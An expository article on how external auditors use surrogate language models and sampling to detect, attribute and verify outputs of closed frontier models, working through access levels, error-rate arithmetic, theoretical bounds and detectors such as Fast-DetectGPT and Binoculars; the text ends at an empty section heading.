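# How far surrogate models let outside auditors detect and attribute frontier model outputs

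## What auditors can see without the weights, and how a surrogate helps

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The companies that build the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep those weights private and sell access through an API, which takes a prompt and returns a reply. Researchers, regulators and customers who want to check such a model from outside therefore have to work with its outputs. A common method is to use the probabilities from a different model, which they can run themselves, in place of the hidden model's. This substitute is called a surrogate model, or a "proxy" in many papers, and the hidden model that produced the output is called the source model.

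### From token probabilities to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every token in its vocabulary based on all the tokens so far. To write, the model draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The model can also run over text that somebody else wrote and compute, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next.

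Suppose a model treats each word of "The ship left at dawn" as one token and gives the five words probabilities of 0.10, 0.01, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, each conditional on the words before it. (These numbers are invented.) The probability of the sentence is their product, 0.000006. Such products shrink towards zero quickly, so people usually add the logarithms instead: −2.30 − 4.61 − 1.61 − 2.30 − 1.20 = −12.02. This sum is the sentence's log-likelihood. If the last word were "custard", with a probability of 0.0001, the log-likelihood would be −20.03.

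For a text x of L tokens, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, write the same two steps as

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})

LL(x) = (1/L) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})]

where dividing by L makes short and long texts comparable. The ship sentence then scores −2.40 per token.

Suppose a surrogate gives the same five words probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, for a total log-probability of −12.43. The two models disagree on three of the five words, but their totals for the sentence are close. This is roughly the hope behind surrogate scoring. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) argues that a detector need not reproduce the source model's exact distribution and only has to measure how well some competent model predicts the tokens. *On the Salience of Low-Probability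 Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) bases the case on regularities that modern models share despite their different architectures. By contrast, *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such detectors perform well only when the surrogate's distribution is close to the source model's, and that a single fixed surrogate is often not close enough.

The probabilities above also depend on whatever came before "The". If the prompt asked for a sentence about a ship, "ship" was far more likely than 0.01. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the source of a text as a model plus a generation condition, which covers the prompt, the domain and any other context. Outside auditors don't know that condition for a text found in the wild, so even an auditor with the weights would compute a somewhat different probability from the one the model used to generate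 the text.

### The ladder of access

What an auditor can compute depends on what she can obtain. From least to most:

1. She has a found text and nothing else. It may be an essay or a product review, and she may not know which model, if any, produced it.
2. She can send prompts to an endpoint (one address at which a provider serves a named model) and read the replies, without probabilities. This is text-only access.
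3. With each token of a reply, the endpoint also returns its log probability and those of the k likeliest alternatives.
4. She can submit a text of her own and get back the log probability of every token in it.
5. She has the weights, and can run the model, inspect its internal activations and train it further.

The literature also classifies access as black-, grey- or white-box, but does not always use these terms the same way. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" for an auditor who can design and send inputs and study the outputs, which they consider too little for a rigorous audit. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as sampling probabilities, and white-box access covers the whole system. They also define "outside-the-box" access, which means access to documents, training data and findings from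 internal tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-, grey- and white-box access with increasing amounts of such information. In papers on text detection, however, "black-box" often means only that the source model is inaccessible, so the term also covers an auditor who cannot prompt that model at all. A result labelled "black-box" can therefore belong to either level 1 or level 2, which differ greatly.

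How much access helps an auditor depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different levels of access, numbers of queries and sizes of the auditor's own model. Queries and compute mattered more than access for estimating a fairness gap, but access was decisive for catching a developer who reported a response to a different input. Neither task involves tracing text to a model, so the study is mostly a reason not to assume how much access matters for that task.

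The step from level 3 to level 4 looks small but matters a great deal, because an auditor with a suspicious essay needs the probabilities of the essay's tokens, and those of the model's own reply are of little use to her. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, describes an option to return log probabilities for output tokens, with up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. The auditor could submit the essay up to a given token, request one more, and check whether the essay's actual next token is among the 20. If it is missing, she learns only that its probability was no higher than the lowest one on the list. This takes about one call per token, and a chat model may well answer the fragment instead of continuing it.

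Several of the newest models no longer offer level 3 either. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort, the amount of work the model does before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. About a year later, a developer asked why they had disappeared (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), and the reply on Google's forum was that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

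Hosts of open-weight models reveal more. DeepInfra, for example, returns the log probability of each generated token and up to 20 alternatives. But because anyone can download the weights of these models, an auditor with enough hardware could reach level 5 on her own.

For most frontier models, the realistic choice is between levels 1 and 2. A surrogate gives the auditor level-4 numbers, but from a different model. Sampling gives noisy estimates of those numbers for the source model itself. Niu and colleagues submit the first words of a text to the hidden model many times, record the first word of each reply, and use the tally to estimate the probability of the real next word. They drew 100 samples per word on open models and only 10 on commercial ones to save money. With 10 samples, a plain count cannot register any probability between zero and 10%, so they also give partial credit to sampled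 words similar in meaning to the real one.

### Four tasks, and who chooses the text

Auditors bring four different questions to these outputs.

Detection means determining whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Attribution means identifying which model wrote it, or at least which family of models. Ko and colleagues frame this as a choice among families such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Verification means checking whether the model behind an endpoint is the one the provider claims to serve. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a provider who saves money by serving a cheaper model, an older version, or a quantized copy (one that stores the weights at lower precision). Membership inference means determining whether a given text was in a model's training data, which bears on copyright and privacy.

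Audits also differ in how specific a target they try to identify. Bruckner distinguishes a checkpoint, which is one fixed set of weights, from the endpoint advertised as serving it and from the family of related checkpoints it belongs to. Reliably recognising the Qwen family does not show that an endpoint runs the particular Qwen model the customer is paying for.

The tasks also differ in how much control the auditor has over the text. Detection and attribution are usually passive, meaning that the text already exists and the auditor did not write the prompt, cannot request another sample, and must work with the length available. Verification is active, because the auditor chooses the questions and can repeat them to get a distribution of answers. Membership inference falls in between, because the text is fixed but the auditor can query the model about it.

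Even active auditors do not control everything that shapes a model's output. The provider can insert a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before the auditor's message. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found that a one-line question to xAI's Grok 4.7 used 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. The number of extra tokens stayed the same whatever he sent, and he could not see what they contained. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. Bruckner wanted each one-word answer to be sampled directly from the next-token distribution, so he excluded models whose reasoning phase users cannot switch off. He also excluded some flagship endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens for a single visible word and exposed no reasoning.

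Surrogates are better suited to detecting model outputs than to testing whether a text was in a model's training set. Detection looks for traits that many models may share, so a different model's probabilities can be informative. Training-set membership is a fact about one particular model. A surrogate trained on other data can indicate how ordinary a text is, which helps auditors judge whether the hidden model's score is suspiciously high, but it cannot supply that score.

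### Off-the-shelf surrogates, fitted surrogates and reference profiles

An off-the-shelf surrogate is a published model that the auditor runs unchanged. It needs the fewest resources and is the only option that requires nothing from the source model. Much of the detection literature calls detectors built this way "zero-shot", which *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) defines as using only the text and a surrogate, with no additional training data. These detectors differ mainly in the formula they apply to the surrogate's probabilities.

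A fitted surrogate is one adjusted with material from the source model. Wong and colleagues describe several ways to fit one, which require different kinds of access from the provider. DALD, an earlier method, fine-tunes the surrogate on the source model's text. Glimpse rebuilds the full next-token distribution from top-k probabilities, so it requires level 3; Wong and colleagues note that the GPT-4 outputs it relied on by default are no longer available. Their own method, kNNProxy, leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. It stores many contexts from the source model's writing, each with the token that followed it. At every position in a new text, it retrieves the nearest stored contexts and blends the distribution of the tokens that followed them with the surrogate's own distribution. Text-only access or an existing collection of the source model's writing is enough for this method.

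The reference profile method doesn't use a surrogate. Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions such as "Name a smell", about eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown endpoint, he asks it the same questions and finds the model whose counts make its answers most likely. A model that answers "petrichor" where most others answer "lavender" tends to do so again. With forty answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

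A profile is in effect a good estimate of the source model's distribution at a few dozen prompts, with no information about any other prompt. Profiles therefore work very well when the auditor picks the prompts, but they cannot help with an essay of unknown origin. A surrogate gives an estimate for every possible context, although all of its estimates are somewhat wrong.

Readers should distinguish between these methods, because all of them can identify a model without its weights but their accuracy differs widely. In a test by Ko and colleagues with five model families, where guessing would score 20%, attribution using scores from Binoculars, a detector that compares two published models, was 46% accurate. Their own method uses fitted surrogates, training a small add-on to a public model for each family. It reached 99.7% on text from the same domains and model versions as its training data.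 The higher figure depends on that training, so it does not show what an outsider can do with a downloaded model alone. Parikh's 92.5% is not evidence about either downloaded or fitted surrogates.

*Beyond Global Scalars* uses a single public model with half a billion parameters to score text from six frontier models, four closed and two open-weight. Its detector does only 3 to 7 AUROC points worse on the closed models (AUROC is a measure of accuracy, defined below). Treating that gap as the effect of not having the weights would be a subtler version of this mistake. The small model stood in for all six, so the comparison doesn't show what the real weights would have added. Its probabilities also feed just one branch of a larger detector, and the rest of the detector contributes to the accuracy too.

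### Error rates and base rates

A detector scores each text and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100 and report it in points. In membership inference, texts from the training data take the place of the machine texts.

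AUROC can badly mislead anyone who cares about false accusations, because it gives weight to thresholds that no one would use. Niu and colleagues compared their method with an older one on 128-token texts and the open model OPT-6.7B. The two had similar AUROCs, 0.872 and 0.855, but at a 5% false positive rate the new method caught 49.0% of the training texts and the older one caught 14.4%.

Attribution is usually measured by accuracy, and the list of candidates matters most. Closed-set attribution chooses from a fixed list that is assumed to contain the source. If the text came from a model outside the list, the method still picks the nearest member, perhaps by a wide margin. New models appear every few weeks, so any closed list is soon out of date. Open-set attribution allows for sources that the auditor has never sampled, and at minimum it must be able to return no match. Parikh cites an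 earlier method, FLIPS, that identified 96% of 237 configured models in the closed-set case and 90% in the open-set case. In his own audit, he had no adequate profile for Qwen3.5 122B, so he did not score the four endpoints advertised as serving it.

When machine-written text is rare, a large share of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 documents (5%) are machine-written. A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 450 of them and wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 human-written documents, so about one flag in six would be wrong. If only 0.5% of the documents were machine-written, the same detector would flag 45 correctly and about 100 wrongly, so most of its flags would be wrong.

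If the false positive rate is tightened to 0.01%, the detector wrongly flags about one document in the original pile of 10,000, and correctly flags 450 if the true positive rate stays at 90%. The true positive rate usually falls, however, because lowering the false positive rate of the same detector requires a stricter threshold, which also lets more machine texts through. If it fell to 40%, the auditor would catch 200 machine texts and miss 300. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a university deciding on expulsions, but it would be a poor one for someone estimating how much of the web is synthetic, unless she corrects for the misses.

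The same arithmetic applies to endpoints. Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one threshold his test rejects 7.3% of honest claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. If 4 endpoints in 100 served a substitute model, such a test would catch nearly all four but also flag about seven of the other 96.

A false positive rate of 0.01% is hard even to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on 30,000 human texts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.01%. The main test set in Ko and colleagues' benchmark has 1,997 human texts, which is respectable for the field, but a single false alarm on it is a rate of 0.05%.

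## The theory of detection with a mismatched surrogate

### The best possible rule and its missing parts

Suppose an auditor knew, for every possible text x, the probability m(x) that the source model writes it and the probability h(x) that a person does. Her best detector would be the likelihood-ratio rule, which flags x whenever m(x)/h(x) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule catches more machine text at the same false positive rate. If the model writes the ship sentence with probability 0.000006 and people write it with probability 0.000002, the ratio is 3, which is modest evidence that the model wrote it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) uses the logarithm of this ratio, log m(x) − log h(x), as the ideal evidence score.

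The auditor knows neither m(x) nor h(x). In place of m(x), she uses q(x), the probability a surrogate model assigns to the text. Nobody has h(x), because human writers do not provide next-token probabilities. The simplest detectors omit the denominator, h(x), and flag any text with a high q(x) per token, so they also flag predictable human writing.

Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable to a language model. Using the source model's real weights would not have fixed this, because the detectors lacked h(x). A mismatched surrogate adds further losses.

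### How well any detector can do

Even with both probabilities, the auditor makes mistakes whenever people and the model can write the same texts. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ · Σ |m(x) − h(x)|, summed over all texts x

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions of text is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

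From this, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a ceiling on AUROC. At a false positive rate of f, the true positive rate is at most f + TV, and never more than 1. AUROC is the area under the true positive rate as f runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot exceed the area under that limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch at most 11% of machine texts. To catch 90% at that rate, the TV would have to be at least 0.89.

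The formula is sound, but Sadasivan and colleagues also argue that detection will get harder as models improve, which assumes that better models have a smaller TV from human text. They support this assumption with two small experiments, one on toy sequences of three tokens and the other on GPT-2 models of increasing size, with the whole vocabulary merged into five groups to make TV computable. Merging tokens cannot increase TV, so the GPT-2 estimates are lower limits, and a falling lower limit does not show that the true distance fell. Developers also train chat models to be useful, which is a different aim from writing as people do. Detection has so far remained accurate in some settings. A fine-tuned classifier in *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.9994 on text like its training data, which by the formula above requires a TV of at least 0.96.

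### Evidence adds up over many texts

When TV is 0.1, a single text is nearly useless as evidence, but an auditor may have hundreds of texts from one account. In reply to the pessimistic reading, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that as long as TV is above zero, enough independent texts from the same source make it possible to tell whether a person or a model wrote them. If TV is 0.1, the model produces some set of texts 10 percentage points more often than people do, say 40% of the time against 30%. Among 300 texts, about 120 should come from that set if the model wrote them and about 90 if people did, and chance typically moves either count by only about 8.

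They calculate that detection needs (1/TV²) · log(2/(1 − AUROC)) texts. For a TV of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.9, that is 100 × log 20, or about 300. This calculation assumes that the best detector reaches Sadasivan's upper bound at every threshold, but their proof shows this for only one. Without the assumption, the same argument gives about 460 texts, and the number still scales as 1/TV².

These figures are also for the least favourable case, and many pairs of distributions with a TV of 0.1 need far fewer texts. If the ideal scores followed two bell curves of equal width, about 52 texts would be enough. If the only difference were a phrase that the model used in one in ten texts and people never used, 16 texts would be enough.

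This result assumes that the texts are independent. A bot's posts may come close to that, but a student's essay is a single text whose sentences share a topic, a prompt and a writer. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts and show that stronger dependence increases the number of texts required. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts at a time instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If scores were normally distributed, a second independent text would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so I would not read that jump as a measure of how fast evidence accumulates.

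*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had earlier described the same accumulation within a single text. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine texts that the best detector misses shrinks roughly as exp(−n·D), where n is the number of tokens and D is the model's error in predicting human text, beyond the error that the text's own unpredictability makes unavoidable. Better models have a smaller D, so an auditor needs longer texts to detect their output. The simple form of the result treats tokens as independent draws.

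### "Human" is many distributions

All of these results assume a single distribution of human writing, h(x). But schoolchildren, lawyers and scientists working in a second language write differently, and an assessor rarely knows how a given person writes. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out the consequences for universities. Suppose 10% of students write so much like the model that their distributions are within a TV of 0.05 of it. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays, because its detection rate and its false positive rate for them can differ by at most 0.05. The false positive rate across all students is therefore at least 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students. If the university instead requires a false positive rate below 1% for every student, the detector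 can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

Nobody has measured the 10% or the 0.05, as Garland acknowledges, and the second figure is demanding. If a student always writes in one narrow style that the model uses in 5% of its essays, the TV between them is at least 0.95, because the student never writes in the styles of the model's other essays. A large group of students with different narrow styles can be much closer to the model than any of its members, so Garland's version for groups is more useful. A group's average false positive rate is at least the detector's true positive rate minus the TV between the group's pooled writing and the model's. With a TV of 0.3 and a true positive rate of 80%, the detector flags at least half of the group's honest essays.

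These limits bind an auditor who has the source model's weights just as tightly as one who has only a surrogate.

### The mismatch bound

Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Mismatch Risk*, offer a formula for the further cost of using the wrong model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log m(x) − log q(x) over texts that the source model writes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. For any score T that always lies between −B and B, they prove that

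|average T on source texts − average T on surrogate texts| ≤ B · √(2·KL)

The proof starts from the difference between the averages, which is the sum over all texts of T(x) · (m(x) − q(x)). Since T never exceeds B in size, that sum is at most B · Σ |m(x) − q(x)|, which is 2B times the TV between the two models. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so the difference is at most B · √(2·KL).

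For texts of ordinary length, the bound is almost always uninformative. Two averages of a score between −B and B can never differ by more than 2B, and the right-hand side reaches 2B when KL is 2 nats. KL adds up over tokens, so a text of 100 tokens reaches 2 nats with an average divergence of only 0.02 nats per token. Even a small disagreement can exceed that average. If the source model gives "dawn" a probability of 0.30, the surrogate gives it 0.20, and they agree on the relative odds of everything else, the divergence at that position is 0.028 nats. At that rate, the bound becomes uninformative after 71 tokens, or about a paragraph.

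The bound is still very loose below 2 nats. Log-likelihoods have no lower limit, so a detector must clip them before the bound applies. Wong and colleagues got their best results by clipping each token's log probability at −7.5, which makes B equal to 3.75 once the scores are centred on zero. In one of their examples, a human answer and a GPT-4 answer to the same question differ by 0.36 per token, even after the surrogate is fitted. The bound guarantees a shift smaller than that only if the KL for the whole text is below 0.0045 nats.

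More fundamentally, the bound describes the wrong substitution. It applies one fixed score to two sets of texts, the source's and the surrogate's, whereas an auditor without the source's weights has one set of texts and scores it with the surrogate instead of the source. The formula also omits human texts, although AUROC depends on how their scores overlap with those of machine texts.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the best surrogate is the one with the smallest divergence from the source. Their measurements mostly support this. With Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used detector, average AUROC fell from 0.94 with the source model's own weights to 0.71 with another model's. But on text from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, a small Qwen model gave an AUROC of 0.88, while gpt-oss-20b's own probabilities gave 0.68, even though a model's divergence from itself is zero.

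Information theorists have studied the test's errors directly, which is closer to what an auditor needs. *Error Exponents of Mismatched Likelihood Ratio Testing* (2020) and *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) let the true distributions lie anywhere within a given divergence of those used in the test, and calculate the slowest rate at which errors can shrink as observations accumulate. To apply these results, an auditor would need independent observations and a known limit on the divergence, but tokens are not independent, and she cannot compute the divergence without the source model's probabilities.

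### The retrieval bound

A fitted surrogate should be closer to the source, and Wong and colleagues try to prove how close the distribution that kNNProxy retrieves from stored contexts gets. With probability at least 1 − δ, they show, the difference between the source's next-token distribution and the retrieved one, summed over the vocabulary, is at most

L · r + V · √(log(2V/δ) / (2k))

Here r is the average distance to the retrieved contexts, L is how quickly the source's distribution changes with that distance, V is the vocabulary size, and k is the effective number of neighbours. The first term is the error from using contexts that are similar but not identical, and the second is sampling noise.

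The left-hand side can never exceed 2, because each distribution sums to 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a δ of 0.05 and 1,024 neighbours (the largest number they tried), the second term alone is about 4,200. Bringing it down to 2 would require some 4.5 billion neighbours, but their largest datastore had about 6 million entries.

The problem comes mostly from the proof, which allows the estimation error for every token in the vocabulary to be as large as the worst one. In practice, a few tokens have most of the probability. If only 20 tokens were possible at some position, the expected sampling error with 1,024 equally weighted neighbours would be at most √(20/1024), or 0.14. That would be a useful guarantee, although L would remain unknown. The theorem also covers only the retrieved distribution, not the blend that the detector uses.

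Wong and colleagues use the formula mainly as a guide to the tradeoff between using near neighbours and using many. They discard the constants and choose the number of neighbours separately for each token. This raised AUROC to 0.911, from 0.906 with the best fixed number.

### Ranking texts is enough for detection

Neither bound explains why surrogates work as often as they do. The reason is that AUROC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks texts. Imagine a world with four possible texts, which people, a source model and two surrogates produce with these probabilities:

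| Text | People | Source | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The likelihood ratio of source to people falls from 4 for text 1 to 0.25 for text 4, so the best detector ranks the texts in that order, with an AUROC of 0.75. Surrogate A's probabilities are badly wrong, diverging from the source's by 0.23 nats, but they put the texts in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.75. Surrogate B is about ten times closer to the source, at 0.024 nats, but it swaps texts 1 and 2, which lowers its AUROC to 0.70.

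For real texts, we can ask when a surrogate will rank machine writing above human writing on average. Let a text's surprise be −log q(x). Its average over a set of texts is their entropy, H, which is how unpredictable they are under their own distribution, plus their divergence from the surrogate. The gap between human and machine text is then

[H(people) − H(source)] + [KL(people, surrogate) − KL(source, surrogate)]

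Log-likelihood detection works only if this gap is positive. The source can differ greatly from the surrogate, as long as human text differs from it even more or is inherently less predictable. *DivScore* (2025) assumes normally distributed scores and derives an AUROC that rises with the second bracket. It omits the first bracket, which is safe only if human and machine text are about equally unpredictable.

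The sign of the gap also determines whether longer texts help. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that when one model scores another's text, the average surprise per token settles quickly around a fixed value, the cross-entropy between the two, as the text grows. Longer texts therefore help if human and machine texts settle around different values in the order the detector assumes, but make it more reliably wrong if that order is reversed. The reversal does occur in practice. In tests by Sun and colleagues, plain log-likelihood from a mismatched surrogate had an average AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. An auditor could correct this by reversing the score, but only if she knew the order was reversed.

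### Separating two similar models is harder

Suppose people choose among "begin", "start" and "kick off", using "kick off" 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. Two models never use "kick off". Model 1 chooses "begin" 60% of the time and "start" 40%, and model 2 reverses those proportions. A surrogate assigns a probability of 0.45 each to "begin" and "start" and 0.10 to "kick off". An auditor who scores a single word by its surrogate probability can separate either model from people with an AUROC of 0.70. The same method can't separate the two models from each other, because every word from either model scores 0.45, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 however many words the auditor collects. An auditor who knew each model's word frequencies could reach 0.9 with about 20 such words.

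To tell the models apart, the auditor needs a surrogate for each and must compare log q₁(x) with log q₂(x). On text from model 1, the average difference per token is

KL(model 1, surrogate 2) − KL(model 1, surrogate 1)

With perfect surrogates, this average difference equals the divergence between the two models, which might be as little as 0.01 nats per token for successive versions of one model. If surrogate 1 is 0.03 nats from model 1 and surrogate 2 is only 0.02 nats from it, the average difference on model 1's text is −0.01, and the auditor names the wrong model with more confidence as the text gets longer. If human text were 0.5 nats per token away from both surrogates, and about as unpredictable as the models' text, the same errors would hardly affect detection.

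## Experiments with off-the-shelf surrogates

The choice of off-the-shelf surrogate and the formula that turns its probabilities into a score both affect how well the surrogate ranks machine texts above human ones.

### Four scoring formulas

The simplest formula is plain likelihood, the average log probability per token. A high value is evidence that a machine wrote the text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this formula on text from five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using each source model's own weights to compute the likelihood. The average AUROC was 0.95 on short stories and 0.83 on news articles. On news, it fell from 0.86 for GPT-2, the smallest model, to 0.77 for GPT-NeoX, the largest.

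Likelihood also depends on the topic, which the prompt may have dictated. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. When scored without the prompt, the reply had an average negative log probability of 2.20 under their surrogate. This is well above the mean for both human and machine texts in their data, so a likelihood detector would attribute the reply to a person. The other three formulas deal with this by comparing the text's likelihood with a baseline that depends on the text itself.

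DetectGPT gets its baseline from rewrites. A gap-filling model called T5 replaces random two-word spans covering about 15% of the text, and repeats this to produce k different rewrites, usually 100. The surrogate q then scores the original text x and every rewrite x̃ᵢ:

d(x) = log q(x) − (1/k) · [log q(x̃₁) + … + log q(x̃_k)]

The final score is d(x) divided by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that machine text sits near a local peak of the model's probability, so small changes tend to lower that probability, while changes to human text may lower or raise it. With the source model's weights, DetectGPT raised the average AUROC on news from 0.83 to 0.97, but it needs about a hundred scoring passes per text.

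Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewrites with alternative tokens. At each position, one pass of the surrogate already yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the options after "President" include "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11. From these probabilities we can compute the mean and variance that the log probability would have at position j if the surrogate itself drew the token:

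μⱼ = Σ q(v) · log q(v)

σⱼ² = Σ q(v) · (log q(v))² − μⱼ²

Both sums run over all tokens v, and q(v) is short for the probability of v given the text before position j. The score is the text's log-likelihood minus its expected value, in units of standard deviation:

score(x) = [log q(x) − Σ μⱼ] / √(Σ σⱼ²)

Bao and colleagues scored one set of news texts in 233 seconds this way, while DetectGPT took about 22 hours.

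Suppose an auditor scores the last three words of two invented fragments, "The capybara studied distant galaxies" and "Once upon a mattress". In the capybara fragment, the surrogate gives each of the three words a probability of 0.4, and three alternatives 0.2 each. The expected log probability at each position is 0.4 · log 0.4 + 3 · 0.2 · log 0.2 = −1.33, and the variance is 0.115. In the other fragment, the surrogate considers only two options at each position. It gives "upon" and "a" a probability of 0.9 each, and "mattress" 0.1.

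| | "studied distant galaxies" | "upon a mattress" |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the words used | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
| Log-likelihood | −2.75 | −2.51 |
| Expected log-likelihood | −4.00 | −0.98 |
| Difference | +1.25 | −1.54 |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Fast-DetectGPT score | 2.12 | −1.35 |

Plain likelihood ranks the mattress fragment as slightly more machine-like than the capybara fragment. Fast-DetectGPT ranks the capybara fragment as much more machine-like, because each of its words is the most likely choice in a context with many options, while the mattress fragment departs from a stock phrase.

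Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses nearly the same ingredients but divides them. It takes two related models, a and b, and computes

B(x) = [−Σ log b(xⱼ)] / [−Σ Σ a(v) · log b(v)]

where the outer sums run over positions and the inner one over the vocabulary. The numerator, divided by the number of tokens, is the text's log-perplexity, which is the negative of its average log probability. The denominator, divided the same way, is the cross-perplexity, or the value we would expect if model a had chosen the tokens. Hans and colleagues use Falcon-7B as a and its chat-trained version as b, and they classify texts scoring below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara reply scored 0.73, so Binoculars classified it correctly. If one model plays both roles, the fragments in the table score 0.69 and 2.58.

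Binoculars detected 95% of ChatGPT's news articles at a 0.01% false positive rate, compared with 65% for perplexity alone. The news set had only 2,500 human texts, so this threshold allowed no false positives in the sample, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.12%. Binoculars also flagged three of eleven famous human texts, including the US Constitution, which language models have largely memorized.

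Its results on GPT-4 were inconsistent. In one test on replies to a public collection of prompts, it detected about 90% of the GPT-4 texts. In another test, with prompts from the same collection and GPT-4 as served in March 2024, it detected 54 of 129 GPT-4 texts, compared with 125 of 129 from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Hans and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Why text from another model can score high

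If Fast-DetectGPT's surrogate is the source model itself, and the source draws tokens straight from its distribution, the log probability at each position averages exactly μⱼ. Machine texts then score zero on average, so detection works only if human texts score below zero. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to set a threshold. The scores of long machine texts generated this way approach a standard normal distribution, so the auditor can choose in advance what share of them to miss. That guarantee no longer holds when the surrogate is a different model.

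Bao and colleagues, however, found that machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. An average of 3 is possible only if the generator favours the surrogate's likelier tokens more than the surrogate's own sampling would. Many generators are deliberately set up to do this, for example with a temperature below 1, which shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens. With one fixed pair of models as the surrogate, average AUROC across five open generators was 0.968 under default sampling and 0.999 at a temperature of 0.8. The average was also higher for ChatGPT (0.96) than for the older GPT-3 (0.87). Bao and colleagues suspect that chat training also pushes models towards likely tokens, but they ran ChatGPT at a temperature of 0.8, which may explain some of the difference.

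An off-the-shelf surrogate can therefore detect text from a model it only loosely resembles, because many surrogates can be used to detect a preference for safe word choices. The same reasoning suggests that the method will work less well on text from a generator that samples more freely.

The blind spot in the earlier "begin" and "start" example can also prevent a scoring model from distinguishing human text from machine text. Zhou and colleagues describe a two-token language in which a scoring model gives each token a probability of one half, and therefore gives every text the same likelihood.

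### The case for small surrogates

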